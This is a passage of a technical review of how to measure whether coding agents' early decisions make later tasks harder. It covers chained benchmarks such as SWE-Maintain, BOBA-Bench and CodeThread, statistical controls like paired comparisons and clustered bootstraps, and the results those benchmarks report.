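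ChainSWE gives a cleaner comparison because it counts each bug once. It also shows that later bugs are not harder in themselves. Starting from reference code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61 percent of first bugs, 70 percent of second bugs and 76 percent of third bugs. It fixed 63, 41 and 28 percent when it started from its own code. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs starting from reference code, so the gap between GPT-5.5's results on reference code and on its own code could be smaller for other chains.

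In ChainSWE, most of the gap between starting from reference code and starting from the agents' own code disappears when only whole chains count. SWE-STEPS has the same pattern, though the number of completed chains is small. Across all five models on its 15-chain subset, agents solved 217 of 400 pull requests when starting from reference code and 160 when starting from their own, but they completed 8 of 75 chains from reference code and 9 from their own.

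An agent completes a chain only if it passes every task, so whole-chain success measures how well agents build on their own working code. If that code were often badly designed, it should be a noticeably worse starting point than reference code, but in these two benchmarks it was at most slightly worse. Most of the drop in per-task success seems to come after an earlier failure. However, the chains are short and human developers did the overall design, so any bad decisions by the agent had little time to cause problems.

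### Single-round and multi-round success

Shen and colleagues compare two scores for 13 agents. Single-round success is the share of rounds that an agent passes in one try, starting from reference code. For the multi-round score, MT@4, they run each chain four times under the stop rule and count a round as passed if any of the four runs passes it. If four runs of a five-round chain pass 1, 1, 2 and 4 rounds before failing, MT@4 is 80 percent, although the average run passed 40 percent of the rounds.

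For most agents, single-round success was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on single-round success, at 78.9 percent, but third on MT@4, at 44.0. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two measures to the state of the agent's own code.

The stop rule alone could produce a gap of this size. If an agent had a 76.7 percent chance of passing each round, the single-round figure for Claude Opus 4.7, regardless of the code it started from, its expected score for one run of a nine-round task would be 33 percent. Nine rounds is about the average length. Taking the best of four runs would raise the expected score to 69 percent if the runs failed independently, but would not raise it if they always failed at the same round. The actual MT@4 of 54.0 lies between 33 and 69, so the gap does not prove that the agent's code made later rounds harder.

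Shen and colleagues also report that 57 percent of the failed rounds in multi-round runs were solvable from reference code. This figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since a stopped run gets zero for rounds the agent never attempted.

### Results for current models

Most of these papers tested models that newer ones have since replaced, but Multi-step SWE, from November 2026, tested nine recent models. Its 69 tasks have 574 steps in total and cover nine programming languages, with a time limit of two to four hours per step. Zeng and colleagues ran every model four times on every task and graded each step even after an earlier step had failed.

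Claude Opus 5.5 came first. It passed 56.8 percent of steps but completed the whole task in only 18.5 percent of runs, and it completed 31.9 percent of tasks at least once in four runs. Claude Fable 5.1 completed the whole task in 17.8 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 6.9 percent. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any model. Long chains are still difficult, even for models that pass most of the steps.

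Across all models, a step succeeded 70.2 percent of the time after a passed step and 14.1 percent after a failed one. Causes other than damage from bad code contribute to this difference. Most steps include tests of earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired failure generally causes the next step to fail automatically. Hard projects and weak models also produce many failures in a row. Separating these causes would require runs that start from reference code, which Zeng and colleagues list as future work.

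### What the agent remembers

The agent's conversation can carry over between tasks as well as its code. Shen and colleagues keep the same conversation going through all the rounds, so the agent can look back at its earlier reasoning. In SlopCodeBench, the agent starts each step with a fresh conversation and has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

Jin and colleagues tested agents on fixing bugs in the agents' own code, with and without the earlier conversation. The conversation made almost no difference on average, with 36.5 percent of bugs fixed without it and 36.9 percent with it. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, going from 42.2 to 46.8 percent.

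Carrying memory between tasks can also hurt an agent's performance. Shastry and colleagues keep the conversation in their sequential runs, and had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found that in 20 of them the agent was working on an earlier task. In one case, the agent saw test results from two pull requests earlier, decided that they described its current task, and rewrote that earlier feature instead of fixing the actual bug. Such failures lower a future-modification score for reasons unrelated to the design. A builder who wants to judge the code should therefore start each task with a fresh conversation and clear old logs, though keeping both may be reasonable when the goal is to measure how an agent performs in daily use.

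### Tasks that extend, correct or reverse earlier work

The expense tracker's tasks only add features, so some poor decisions do no harm. Suppose one agent converts each foreign expense at the current exchange rate and stores only the result, while another stores the original amount, the currency and the date. Both can pass all five tasks. A sixth task could change an earlier rule by requiring the program to use the exchange rate from the day of purchase, including for old expenses. The second agent would change one calculation, but the first would no longer have the information it needs to convert the old expenses again.

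EvoCode-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, deliberately includes changes like this. It has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total, 5 to 15 per task, and every task contains at least one correction of earlier behaviour and one conflict with an earlier requirement. The tests have to change along with the requirements, so each round checks only the requirements that still apply. SlopCodeBench reruns all the old tests for its strict score, which leaves little room for a later step to contradict an earlier one.

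In the early rounds of EvoCode-Bench, agents passed 43.2 percent of rounds that extended the program, 31.9 percent of those with corrections and 25.0 percent of those with conflicts. The differences shrank in later rounds, when few runs were left. Changing existing behaviour seems harder than adding to it, but the comparison is between different tasks, and the conflict rounds may simply involve more work.

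Multi-step SWE has a similar pattern with a similar weakness. Agents completed only 2.9 percent of runs on its version upgrades, which sometimes change what an earlier version required. This was the lowest completion rate, compared with 15.0 percent on tasks where the agent makes existing code faster without changing its output. But an upgrade task also begins with building the entire system from a specification, and the reference solution for just the first step of the PHP task has about 37,000 lines.

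## Separating earlier decisions from later skill, task difficulty and chance

Suppose an agent works through chains of ten tasks and passes 90 percent of the first tasks but only 60 percent of the tenth ones. Poor early decisions are only one possible cause of the fall. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish between errors that compound, tasks that get harder, and effects of what happened earlier in the run. It helps to split that last group into the worker and the code, and to add chance:

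| Possible cause of the fall | Control |
|---|---|
| The later tasks are harder | Run the same tasks from reference code |
| The later work is weaker, for example because the conversation has grown long | Have the same worker, with a fresh conversation and the same budget, continue from different starting code |
| More things have to go right at once | Multiply the success rates of the separate tasks and compare the product with the chain |
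| Chance | Repeat the runs, and compare two sets of runs that start from identical code |
| Early decisions made the code harder to change | Change only the starting code and see what difference remains |

Compounding affects only scores that require everything to work, such as whole-chain success or SlopCodeBench's strict success, while the other causes can affect any score on later tasks.

### Compounding of independent errors

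If an agent passes each of 20 independent tasks with probability 0.96, it passes all 20 with probability 0.96²⁰, or 44 percent. More than half of its 20-task runs therefore contain a failure, even though no decision in one task affected any other. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this kind of calculation a useful null model, meaning a prediction to test against rather than an established law.

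To test a real chain against it, Peng and colleagues propose starting the agent separately on each task, from code in which all the earlier tasks are complete. This gives a success rate q for each task. The predicted success of the whole chain is the product of these rates, and the "horizon residual" compares it with what happens when the agent does the chain in one go:

expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

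residual = ln(expected / observed)

In their example, an agent makes four repairs in sequence and succeeds at each 80 percent of the time when it starts from prepared code. It should therefore complete all four 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the time. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that the agent did as well as predicted, and a negative one that it did better.

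A positive residual shows that something about the full run hurt the agent, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent's own code may have been hard to extend, or a long conversation may have distracted it. The agent may also have had less time per task than in the separate runs, which is why Peng and colleagues want evaluators to match the budgets and set the prediction before running the chain.

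Evaluators can get the baseline wrong by averaging too early. Suppose a benchmark consists of 20-task chains, half from easy projects, where the agent passes each task 99 percent of the time, and half from hard ones, where it passes 93 percent. Multiplying the average pass rate of 96 percent across 20 tasks predicts that 44 percent of chains succeed. But the easy chains succeed 82 percent of the time and the hard ones 23 percent, so the correct baseline is 53 percent. An evaluator who used the average and observed 44 percent would miss a shortfall of 9 points. Peng and colleagues therefore advise multiplying within each chain first and averaging afterwards.

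Independence is also a strong assumption. With 20 tasks that each succeed 96 percent of the time, whole-chain success can range from 20 percent, if no two failures fall in the same chain, to 96 percent, if all the tasks fail in the same 4 percent of chains.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out long sequences of requests to web services, agents completed 74.4 percent of 20-subtask chains, compared with a baseline of 41.4 percent calculated by multiplying the success rates of separate subtasks. One likely reason is that a model that can handle the early part of a sequence can usually handle the rest. Another is that the chain's grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so a chain can pass with a mistake that would have failed a separate subtask. The comparison is fair only if chains and separate subtasks have to pass the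 same tests.

A looser version of the baseline takes the failure rate from the chains themselves. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests each. For each agent, they calculated how often a chain with no failures so far failed at the next request, then compounded that single rate over 20 requests to predict the share of chains with no failures. The predictions were too high by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

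This fit is weaker evidence for a constant failure rate than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate doubled from 3.3 percent in the first five requests to 6.7 percent in the last five, yet the constant-rate prediction of 39.0 percent was still close to the actual result of 36.1 percent. An average rate can roughly predict the final result even when the rate changes along the way. The rate was also measured on the agents' own code, so it already includes any harm caused by that code. If poor design had made every request a little harder, the fit would be just as good.

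### Why the shape of the curve is not enough

A mixture of easy and hard chains changes how the failure rate develops along the chain, so a rising rate can't be read simply as a measure of growing technical debt. In the example with 99 and 93 percent, 4 percent of all chains fail at the first task. By the twentieth task, most of the hard chains have already failed. The chains still free of failures are mainly easy ones, and only 2.4 percent of them fail at that task. The agent seems to improve, although its failure rate is constant within each chain.

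The same problem arises in research on how task length affects success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that data from the research organisation METR roughly fit a model in which the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord later dropped the hypothesis and concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kind of curve behind this conclusion can't support it, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. Ord's original paper had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

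Running each task more than once recovers some of the missing information. Suppose an agent passes half of all tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25 percent of the time if each run is a coin toss, but 50 percent of the time if the agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. A single run per task can't distinguish these cases, because the pass rate is 50 percent in both. Zhao shows how to use the agreement between repeated runs to test whether the failure rate declines over the course of a task. The test also assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer.

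In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, all ten agents had a higher rate of first failures in the last five requests than in the first five. Hard chains failing early and dropping out would have lowered the later rate, so something else must have raised it. The later requests may be harder, or the code may have become harder to work on. Telling these apart requires giving the same request to the same worker on different code.

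### Who does the later work

When each agent builds only on its own earlier code, as in SWE-CI, an agent that programs well can make up for its own poor early design. A crossed experiment separates the two skills by having each agent continue from the other's code as well as its own.

Suppose agents A and B each do the first five tasks of the same chains. The evaluator saves the code each one leaves, deletes the conversations and logs, and has both agents do tasks six to ten from every saved copy, with the same budget and hidden tests. The later tasks succeed at these rates:

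| | A continues | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A's early code | 70% | 50% |
| B's early code | 74% | 54% |

B's early code is 4 points better than A's, whichever agent continues from it, and A is 20 points better at the later work, whichever code it gets. Ordinary chains would supply only two of these four numbers, the 70 percent for A on its own code and the 54 percent for B on its own. A would then lead by 16 points, which is its 20-point advantage in later work minus its 4-point disadvantage in early code, and a reader might well wrongly conclude that A makes better early decisions.

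The two ordinary numbers fit other explanations equally well. If A succeeded only 66 percent of the time on B's code and everything else stayed the same, each agent would do 4 points better on its own code, perhaps because it finds its own habits easier to follow. Neither early codebase would be better in general, as with the two coffee-machine designs. An average over both agents would hide the fact that the effect depends on which agent does the later work, so a report should give all four numbers.

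If ten agents each continue from every agent's early code, there are 100 pairings. Having two or three fixed workers continue from everyone's early code reduces this to 20 or 30, though the resulting score then holds for those workers and perhaps for similar ones. Publishing the saved code with the score would let others repeat the later tasks with newer workers, which would be useful because models go out of date within months.

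Either way, the 4 points reflect everything in the saved files, including comments, tests the agent wrote and mistakes nobody noticed, as well as how the program is divided into parts.

### Value functions and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, has a standard vocabulary for this. A *state* is the situation the program is in, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the program can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. For policy π and state s:

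V^π(s) = expected total reward when starting from s and following π

The value therefore depends on both the state and the policy. A grandmaster may win from a chess position that a beginner would lose against the same opponent. In the crossed design, the saved codebase is the state, the agent that continues from it is the policy, and later success is the reward. The table has four values, because each of the two codebases has a value under agent A (V^A) and under agent B (V^B). Ordinary chains compare V^A of A's code with V^B of B's code, so both the state and the policy differ.

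A codebase's value under the best possible policy is well defined, and using it could avoid the dependence on who makes the later changes, but nobody has the best possible programmer to measure it with. A very strong programmer might also pass nearly every task from either codebase, so the success rates would be almost the same even if one codebase still took much longer to change.

Credit assignment is the general problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Marvin Minsky described it in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), using games and writing computer programs as examples. In both, the final success or failure is clear, but it follows a very large number of decisions. Richard Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studied the version in which the result arrives long after the actions.

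Programs that learn to play games usually solve this problem by playing a huge number of games and averaging the results. The evaluator of a coding agent can do far fewer runs. But code can be copied exactly, so the evaluator, unlike a player in a real match, can return to the same point as often as needed and change one thing.

### The same task from two starting codebases

Failures also tend to follow failures within a single task, as they did from step to step in Multi-step SWE. In the software runs that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined, an agent's next action was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct action and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. Hard problems may again explain part of the pattern, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

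Cuadron and Gupta checked how much the difficulty of later requests matters. When Claude Fable 5 had failed a request without noticing, it failed the new tests of the next one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent after a request it had got right. When it was given the requests that followed those failures on the developers' code instead, it still failed 13.1 percent. Harder requests therefore explained about half of the 18-point difference, and the remaining 9 points could be due to chance. For Kimi K3, harder requests explained none of the difference.

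The control they used is a paired comparison. For each later task, the same worker makes one attempt from the code under study and one from other code, such as the developers' own, with the same instructions, budget and tests. Score each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure, and call the results Y(own) and Y(reference). The quantity to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, is:

paired difference = average of [Y(own) − Y(reference)] over all later tasks

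When the same task is attempted from two different starting codes, the difference between the results estimates the effect of the starting code. A hard task lowers both results, so its difficulty cancels out. The estimate depends on which code is chosen as the reference, so "6 points worse" means worse than that particular code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes comparisons of this kind with CodeThread, and *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so with SWE-Maintain.

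In SWE-Maintain's chains of three tasks, agents working on their own code solved about 35 percent of second tasks and 45 percent of third tasks. The same agents working on the developers' code went from 39 to 52 percent, which shows that the third tasks were easier. The disadvantage of working on their own code grew from 4.0 to 7.2 points. Without the results on the developers' code, the agents' improvement could be mistaken for a benefit of their early work.

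#### A check on the first task

Both sets of runs start the first task of a chain from identical code, so any difference between their results on that task comes from chance or from a fault in the setup, such as one set running on a slower server. In SWE-Maintain, the agents did 1.8 points better on the first task in the runs that would go on to use their own code, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0 to 3.7. Pan and colleagues infer that running the two sets separately did not cause the lower success on later tasks. This seems right, since the later differences are larger and go the other way.

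The check can't prove that the setup is fair, because it would miss a fault that only shows up later, such as old log files that slow the agent down from the second task on. The evaluator also should not subtract the 1.8 points from later results, since that figure is one noisy measurement of something already known to be zero.

#### Discordant pairs

Suppose an evaluator has 200 later tasks, each attempted once from the agent's own code and once from the reference code. Both attempts succeed on 90 tasks and both fail on 70. The other 40 tasks are discordant pairs, where only one attempt succeeds. The successful attempt starts from the reference code in 28 of these and from the agent's own code in 12. The paired difference is (12 − 28)/200, or −8 percentage points.

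Only the discordant pairs show the direction of the effect. If the starting code made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur about 1.7 percent of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared the success rates of 59 and 51 percent would get a probability of about 11 percent and might miss a real effect.

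Pairing also helps in the same way when comparing two agents. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 of Cuadron and Gupta's 280 chains on its first attempt, and Claude Opus 5 completed 170. Opus 5.5 completed 38 chains that Opus 5 did not, and Opus 5 completed 21 that Opus 5.5 did not. A paired test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.036, while an unpaired test gives 0.16.

Discordant pairs also help in finding causes, because one can read the two attempts side by side. Patel and colleagues collected 454 of them for this purpose. But many such pairs arise by chance. If the worker attempted all 200 tasks twice from the same reference code and got different results on 30, most of the 40 discordant pairs in the example would probably come from ordinary variation between runs. The 28 to 12 split would still be evidence of an effect, but a reader who examined one of the 28 and found something ugly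 in the agent's code could not assume that it caused the failure.

#### Clustering by repository

The 40 coin tosses are independent only if the tasks are. Tasks from the same repository (one project's code and its history) share code, tests and quirks, so one bad early edit can spoil several of them. If the 200 tasks come from 50 repositories, four from each, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.3, the tasks contain only as much information as about 105 independent ones (200/(1 + 3 × 0.3)).

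The usual remedy is a bootstrap clustered by repository. A program draws 50 repositories at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the paired difference using all the tasks from the drawn repositories. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If most of the effect comes from three repositories, the results will vary with how often those three are drawn, and the interval will be wide.

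This can change a conclusion. For the 6.1-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, the clustered interval runs from 0.0 to 11.9, so the evidence is more borderline than it appears from the 3.6 percent.

### Keeping only the early work that passed

An agent's early code may contain mistakes as well as poor design. To look at design alone, an evaluator might keep only the cases in which the early work passed all its tests. But whether the work passed is a result of the agent's early decisions, so those decisions also affect which cases are compared.

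Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 50 easy chains and 50 hard ones. A's early work passes on all 50 easy chains and 40 hard ones, while B's passes on 45 easy and 10 hard. From code that has passed, both agents go on to complete 90 percent of the easy chains and 50 percent of the hard ones. On average, A completes 65 of its 90 remaining chains, or 72 percent, and B completes 45.5 of its 55, or 83 percent. B looks better at building code that lasts only because it failed most of the hard chains early and they no longer count.

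SWE-Maintain's data shows this selection. When starting from the developers' code, the agents resolved 54.3 percent of the later tasks where their own earlier work had passed, and 23.7 percent where it had failed. The agents' earlier mistakes can't have caused this gap, because both groups of tasks started from the developers' code. Tasks that follow a success are on the whole much easier.

A paired comparison removes this distortion. In the invented example, if the reference code were equally good, running the remaining chains from it would also give 72 percent for A's selection and 83 percent for B's, so both paired differences would be zero. The paired comparison still has two limits.

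Comparing only runs whose early work passes the tests has two limits. First, the result applies only to the kinds of cases that pass. If an agent's design decisions do the most harm on large, difficult projects, where its early work rarely passes, the comparison will miss most of that harm. Second, the passing runs may be unusually good ones, because an agent that happens to understand a project well in a given run is more likely both to pass the tests and to write sensible code. Letting the agent retry until it passes, as Cuadron and Gupta do in one experiment, keeps more of the difficult cases, but the result then describes what the agent can produce with a checker's help, not what it produces alone.

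Results for verified code alone are still useful, since a team that tests everything before continuing will mostly build on such code. An evaluator who reports them should also give the results for all cases and the number of cases this selection removed for each agent.

### How many chains

Ten chains of 20 tasks provide 200 results but only ten independent histories. Cuadron and Gupta calculated how precisely several benchmarks can measure a success rate if each chain counts as one observation. At a true rate of about 50 percent, the 95 percent interval is ±5.8 percentage points with their 280 chains, ±15.5 with SlopCodeBench's 36 problems, and ±29.8 with SWE-Milestone's seven projects. When the number of chains, n, is large, the margin is roughly 100/√n points, so halving it takes four times as many chains.

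The margin given for SWE-Milestone is a worst case, which assumes that all the milestones in a project succeed or fail together. If all 98 milestones were independent, the margin would be about 10 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two, which is still too wide to rank agents that differ by a few points.

Running the same chains more often reduces the uncertainty only a little, because most of it comes from which projects are in the benchmark. With one attempt per chain, the interval for Opus 5.5's completion rate ran from 60.4 to 73.0 percent. With eight attempts, it ran from 61.3 to 71.9 percent, which is about a sixth narrower.

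To judge an agent's early decisions, the evaluator also needs many separate early codebases from that agent, because results from a single codebase mostly reflect how well the agent did on one occasion. Suppose the later success rate varies across A's early codebases with a standard deviation of 10 points. If A writes one early codebase and workers continue from it 100 times, the average has a standard error of about 11 points as an estimate of A's early work in general. If A writes 25 codebases and workers continue from each four times, the standard error is about 5 points with the same total of 100 later runs.

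Even a well-designed study needs a lot of data to detect a small effect. In the crossed example, B's early code has a 4-point advantage. If the two results differ in a fifth of the pairs, an evaluator needs nearly 1,000 independent pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage at the 5 percent significance level. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 2,500 runs from each codebase. A finding of "no significant difference" between two agents' early code in a study with 50 chains is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of this size.

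## Finding out whether poor design or undetected errors cause later failures

An agent's early code can cause trouble later because it contains an undetected error or because it is poorly designed. In the expense tracker, rounding converted amounts too early was an undetected error, while storing only the converted amounts was a poor design decision that passed the tests for all five tasks. Both kinds of mistake lower a future-modification score, but more careful testing would have prevented only the rounding error.

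In 2026, three research groups ran paired comparisons of agents working on their own earlier code and on developers' code. The results help separate the effects of poor design from those of undetected errors. Two of the groups (Pan and colleagues; Cuadron and Gupta) found that agents do much worse when their earlier code contains undetected errors, but about as well as on developers' code when it has been verified. Patel and colleagues found that agents do clearly worse on their own earlier code even when it has passed its tests.

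### CodeThread: restoring deleted functions

Patel and colleagues published CodeThread in June. They took tasks from four snapshot benchmarks. Each task has a project, a description of a problem, and tests. In each project, they deleted the bodies of some functions but kept their names and inputs. A language model described what was missing, and an agent restored it. The agent then had to solve the original problem twice, once on the code it had restored and once on the code the developers had written.

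The restored code had to pass every test that passed on the developers' version and fail every test for the problem still to be solved. The two versions therefore behaved the same on these tests.

The agents used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and each ran once per task from each version. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent worked on its own restored code instead of the developers' code. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models had produced acceptable restored code.

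| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The drop averaged 5.5 points across the four models and was larger on tasks that reorganize existing code (8.2 points) than on bug fixes (4.1). GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, 13.1 points, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The reversals are all small. A difference of 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual is one task out of 32, and Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench is one task out of 16. GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks, 187, from either version.

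The overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Including tasks that only some models qualified for, exactly one version succeeded in 454 pairs. It was the developers' version in 292 of them and the agent's in 162. The same task can appear under several models, so the 454 results are not independent, but the split is very uneven.

### SWE-Maintain: three changes in a row

In SWE-Maintain, published in October, the agents make real changes to a project instead of restoring old code. Pan and colleagues built 100 chains of three tasks from 50 Python projects. The tasks are small, with the developers' own solution typically changing 17 lines in one file. Of the 200 second and third tasks, 145 extend, modify or depend on something from earlier in the chain.

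Before running any agents, the team applied the developers' changes in order and checked that the tests of earlier tasks kept passing. The only exceptions were tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. If an agent's code fails an older test, the cause is therefore something the agent wrote or left out, not a conflict between the tasks.

The team ran five agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. These runs gave 1,996 paired later tasks. Every task started in a fresh conversation. The table shows how much better or worse the agents did on their own code than on the developers' code, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

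| The agent's own code at the start of the task | Pairs | Passes the new task's tests | Passes all tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Has inherited failures | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Verified | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Verified, and new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

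All ten combinations of agent program and model did worse on their own code. About two-thirds of the later tasks started from code with inherited failures, and these tasks account for more than 90 percent of the 5.6-point loss.

Some of the 14-point loss arises because inherited failures count against the agent until it repairs them, which the agents almost never did. Only 1.9 percent of the tasks that began with inherited failures ended with all tests passing. The errors also interfered with the new work, since the agents lost 7.6 points on the new task by a measure that ignores the old tests.

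The disadvantage mostly disappeared when the agent's code was verified. For the last row, Pan and colleagues removed ten tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and 18 that they could not check. They conclude that the data rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. This is true of the stricter measure, but the interval for the new task alone includes a disadvantage of 3.8 points. On the 325 tasks that agents completed from both starting points, they used only about 3 percent more tokens on their own code.

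#### What the inherited failures were

The test output shows what had gone wrong in the earlier work:

- In 28 percent of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.
- In 38 percent, the code ran but gave wrong results.
- In 26 percent, the tests looked for a name that did not exist or called a function with inputs it did not accept.
- The remaining 9 percent could not be classified.

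Cases with no valid change aren't evidence of bad design, since there is no new code to judge. Cases with missing names are ambiguous, because an agent may have forgotten to write a function or may have written a good one under a name the developers' tests did not expect. Wrong results are the clearest errors. When the inherited failures were all wrong results, agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task (interval −7.7 to −1.0), so mismatched names can't explain the whole loss.

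#### The unidiff case

One chain comes from unidiff, a library that reads files listing the changes between two versions of a text. The first task was to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the rest of the library could read it like an open file. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash, split the string into lines instead. This removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed.

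The second task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. Starting from the developers' code, the agent wrapped the string as they had and passed. When it started from its own code, it copied its faulty line-splitting into the new part and failed for the same reason as before.

In this case, the developers' solution to the first task also contained most of the answer to the second. An agent that starts from the developers' code gets correct examples to copy, an advantage that has little to do with good structure. Some of the 7.6 points may come from those examples.

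#### The crontab case

The other chain comes from a library that interprets schedules written in the format of crontab, a program that runs jobs at set times. The first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function "xrange". The developers made "xrange" another name for its replacement, "range", at the top of the file. They also defined which types count as numbers there, so code anywhere in the file could use both definitions. The agent from the unidiff case changed only the calls inside the one function that the task exercised.

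Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. The third task was to accept "sun", for Sunday, as the end of a range of weekdays. By then, the file also contained newer code from the project's real history that used the shared definitions. The agent solved the task when it started from the developers' version. When it started from its own version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because "xrange" and the number types were undefined in code unrelated to handling Sundays.

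Pan and colleagues interpret this as a fix that addressed only the symptoms the tests exercised. This case comes closest in their paper to a design decision that causes a failure later, since a shared definition would have protected code written afterward. But the developers wrote the newer code for a file that already had their definitions. Somebody extending the agent's version would probably have written "range", or noticed the error when they first ran the program. Part of the failure therefore comes from adding code written for one version of the project to another.

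### BOBA-Bench: twenty requests and one message

Cuadron and Gupta released BOBA-Bench in November, with much longer chains and newer models. Its 280 chains come from 140 Python projects. Ten models, from GLM-5.3-Flash to Claude Opus 5.5, worked through 20 requests per chain. Each request began a fresh conversation, and the models were not told whether the previous request had succeeded. On average, the final code passed every test in 51 percent of attempts, and Opus 5.5 reached 66.7 percent.

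#### Verified code

To compare agent code with developer code, the researchers let each model retry its early requests until the code passed. After 4, 9 or 14 requests, the model attempted the next request eight times starting from its own verified code and eight times starting from the developers' code. They tested the ten models and an older one, GLM-5.2.

The models' success rates on their own code differed from their rates on the developers' code by −3.6 to +0.8 points, with an average drop of about 1 point. Opus 5.5 succeeded 95.9 percent of the time on its own code and 96.5 percent on the developers'. The interval for the difference excluded zero for three of the eleven models (Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2).

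Differences in percentage points make these effects look smaller than they are, because the models rarely failed whether they started from the developers' code or their own. Opus 5 failed 5.2 percent of requests on the developers' code and 8.8 percent on its own, so its failure rate was about 70 percent higher on its own code. If technical debt were building up, the gap should have grown steadily between 4 and 14 requests, but it did not. However, after 14 requests the interval for a single model is often about ten percentage points wide, so slow growth could have gone unnoticed.

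In this comparison, the agents could not see the tests for earlier requests. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 could see them, they scored 4 to 5 points higher from both starting points, and the gap between the starting points barely changed.

#### Code with an undetected error

The agents failed the next request's own tests far more often after an undetected error. To account for harder requests, Cuadron and Gupta also tested three models on the same requests starting from the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5 percent of the requests on its own faulty code and 13.5 percent on the developers' code. For Kimi K3, the figures were 25.0 and 5.6 percent. Fable 5's difference was smaller and the only one of the three that could be due to chance.

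The agents missed most of these errors despite testing their work. They ran tests before 97 percent of submissions, and in 59 percent of the requests whose own tests failed, the tests the agent ran had all passed.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. At request 8 it added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer can put on a function, in this case to turn it into a command. Request 9 was to make the decorators work together on one function. The agent started that request in a fresh conversation, saw that somebody had only just added the decorators, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. The visible tests passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

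This regression happened at request 9, but better work at request 8 could have prevented it. If the agent had left a test for a label used alone, its own test run would have exposed the mistake. Undetected errors therefore can't always be clearly separated from poor early work, because leaving good tests is part of making a program easy to change.

#### Telling the agent that a check failed

If undetected errors cause later failures, repairing them should help even when the design stays much the same. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by telling agents, once, that an outside check of the last request had failed, without saying what was wrong. Each agent then had one chance to repair its work before the next request.

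In the first version of the experiment, the conversation continued after the failure. Five models repaired between 29 and 45 percent of their errors. Fable 5 failed the next request 5.7 percent of the time when its repair had worked and 22.7 percent when it had not. This comparison overstates the benefit of repair if errors that are easy to fix also do less harm. A fairer comparison includes every case in which the agent received the message, whether or not the repair worked. Measured this way, Fable 5 failed the next request 15.1 percent of the time with the message and 21.8 percent without it. GPT-6 Astra failed 17.7 percent of the time with it and 28.5 percent without it.

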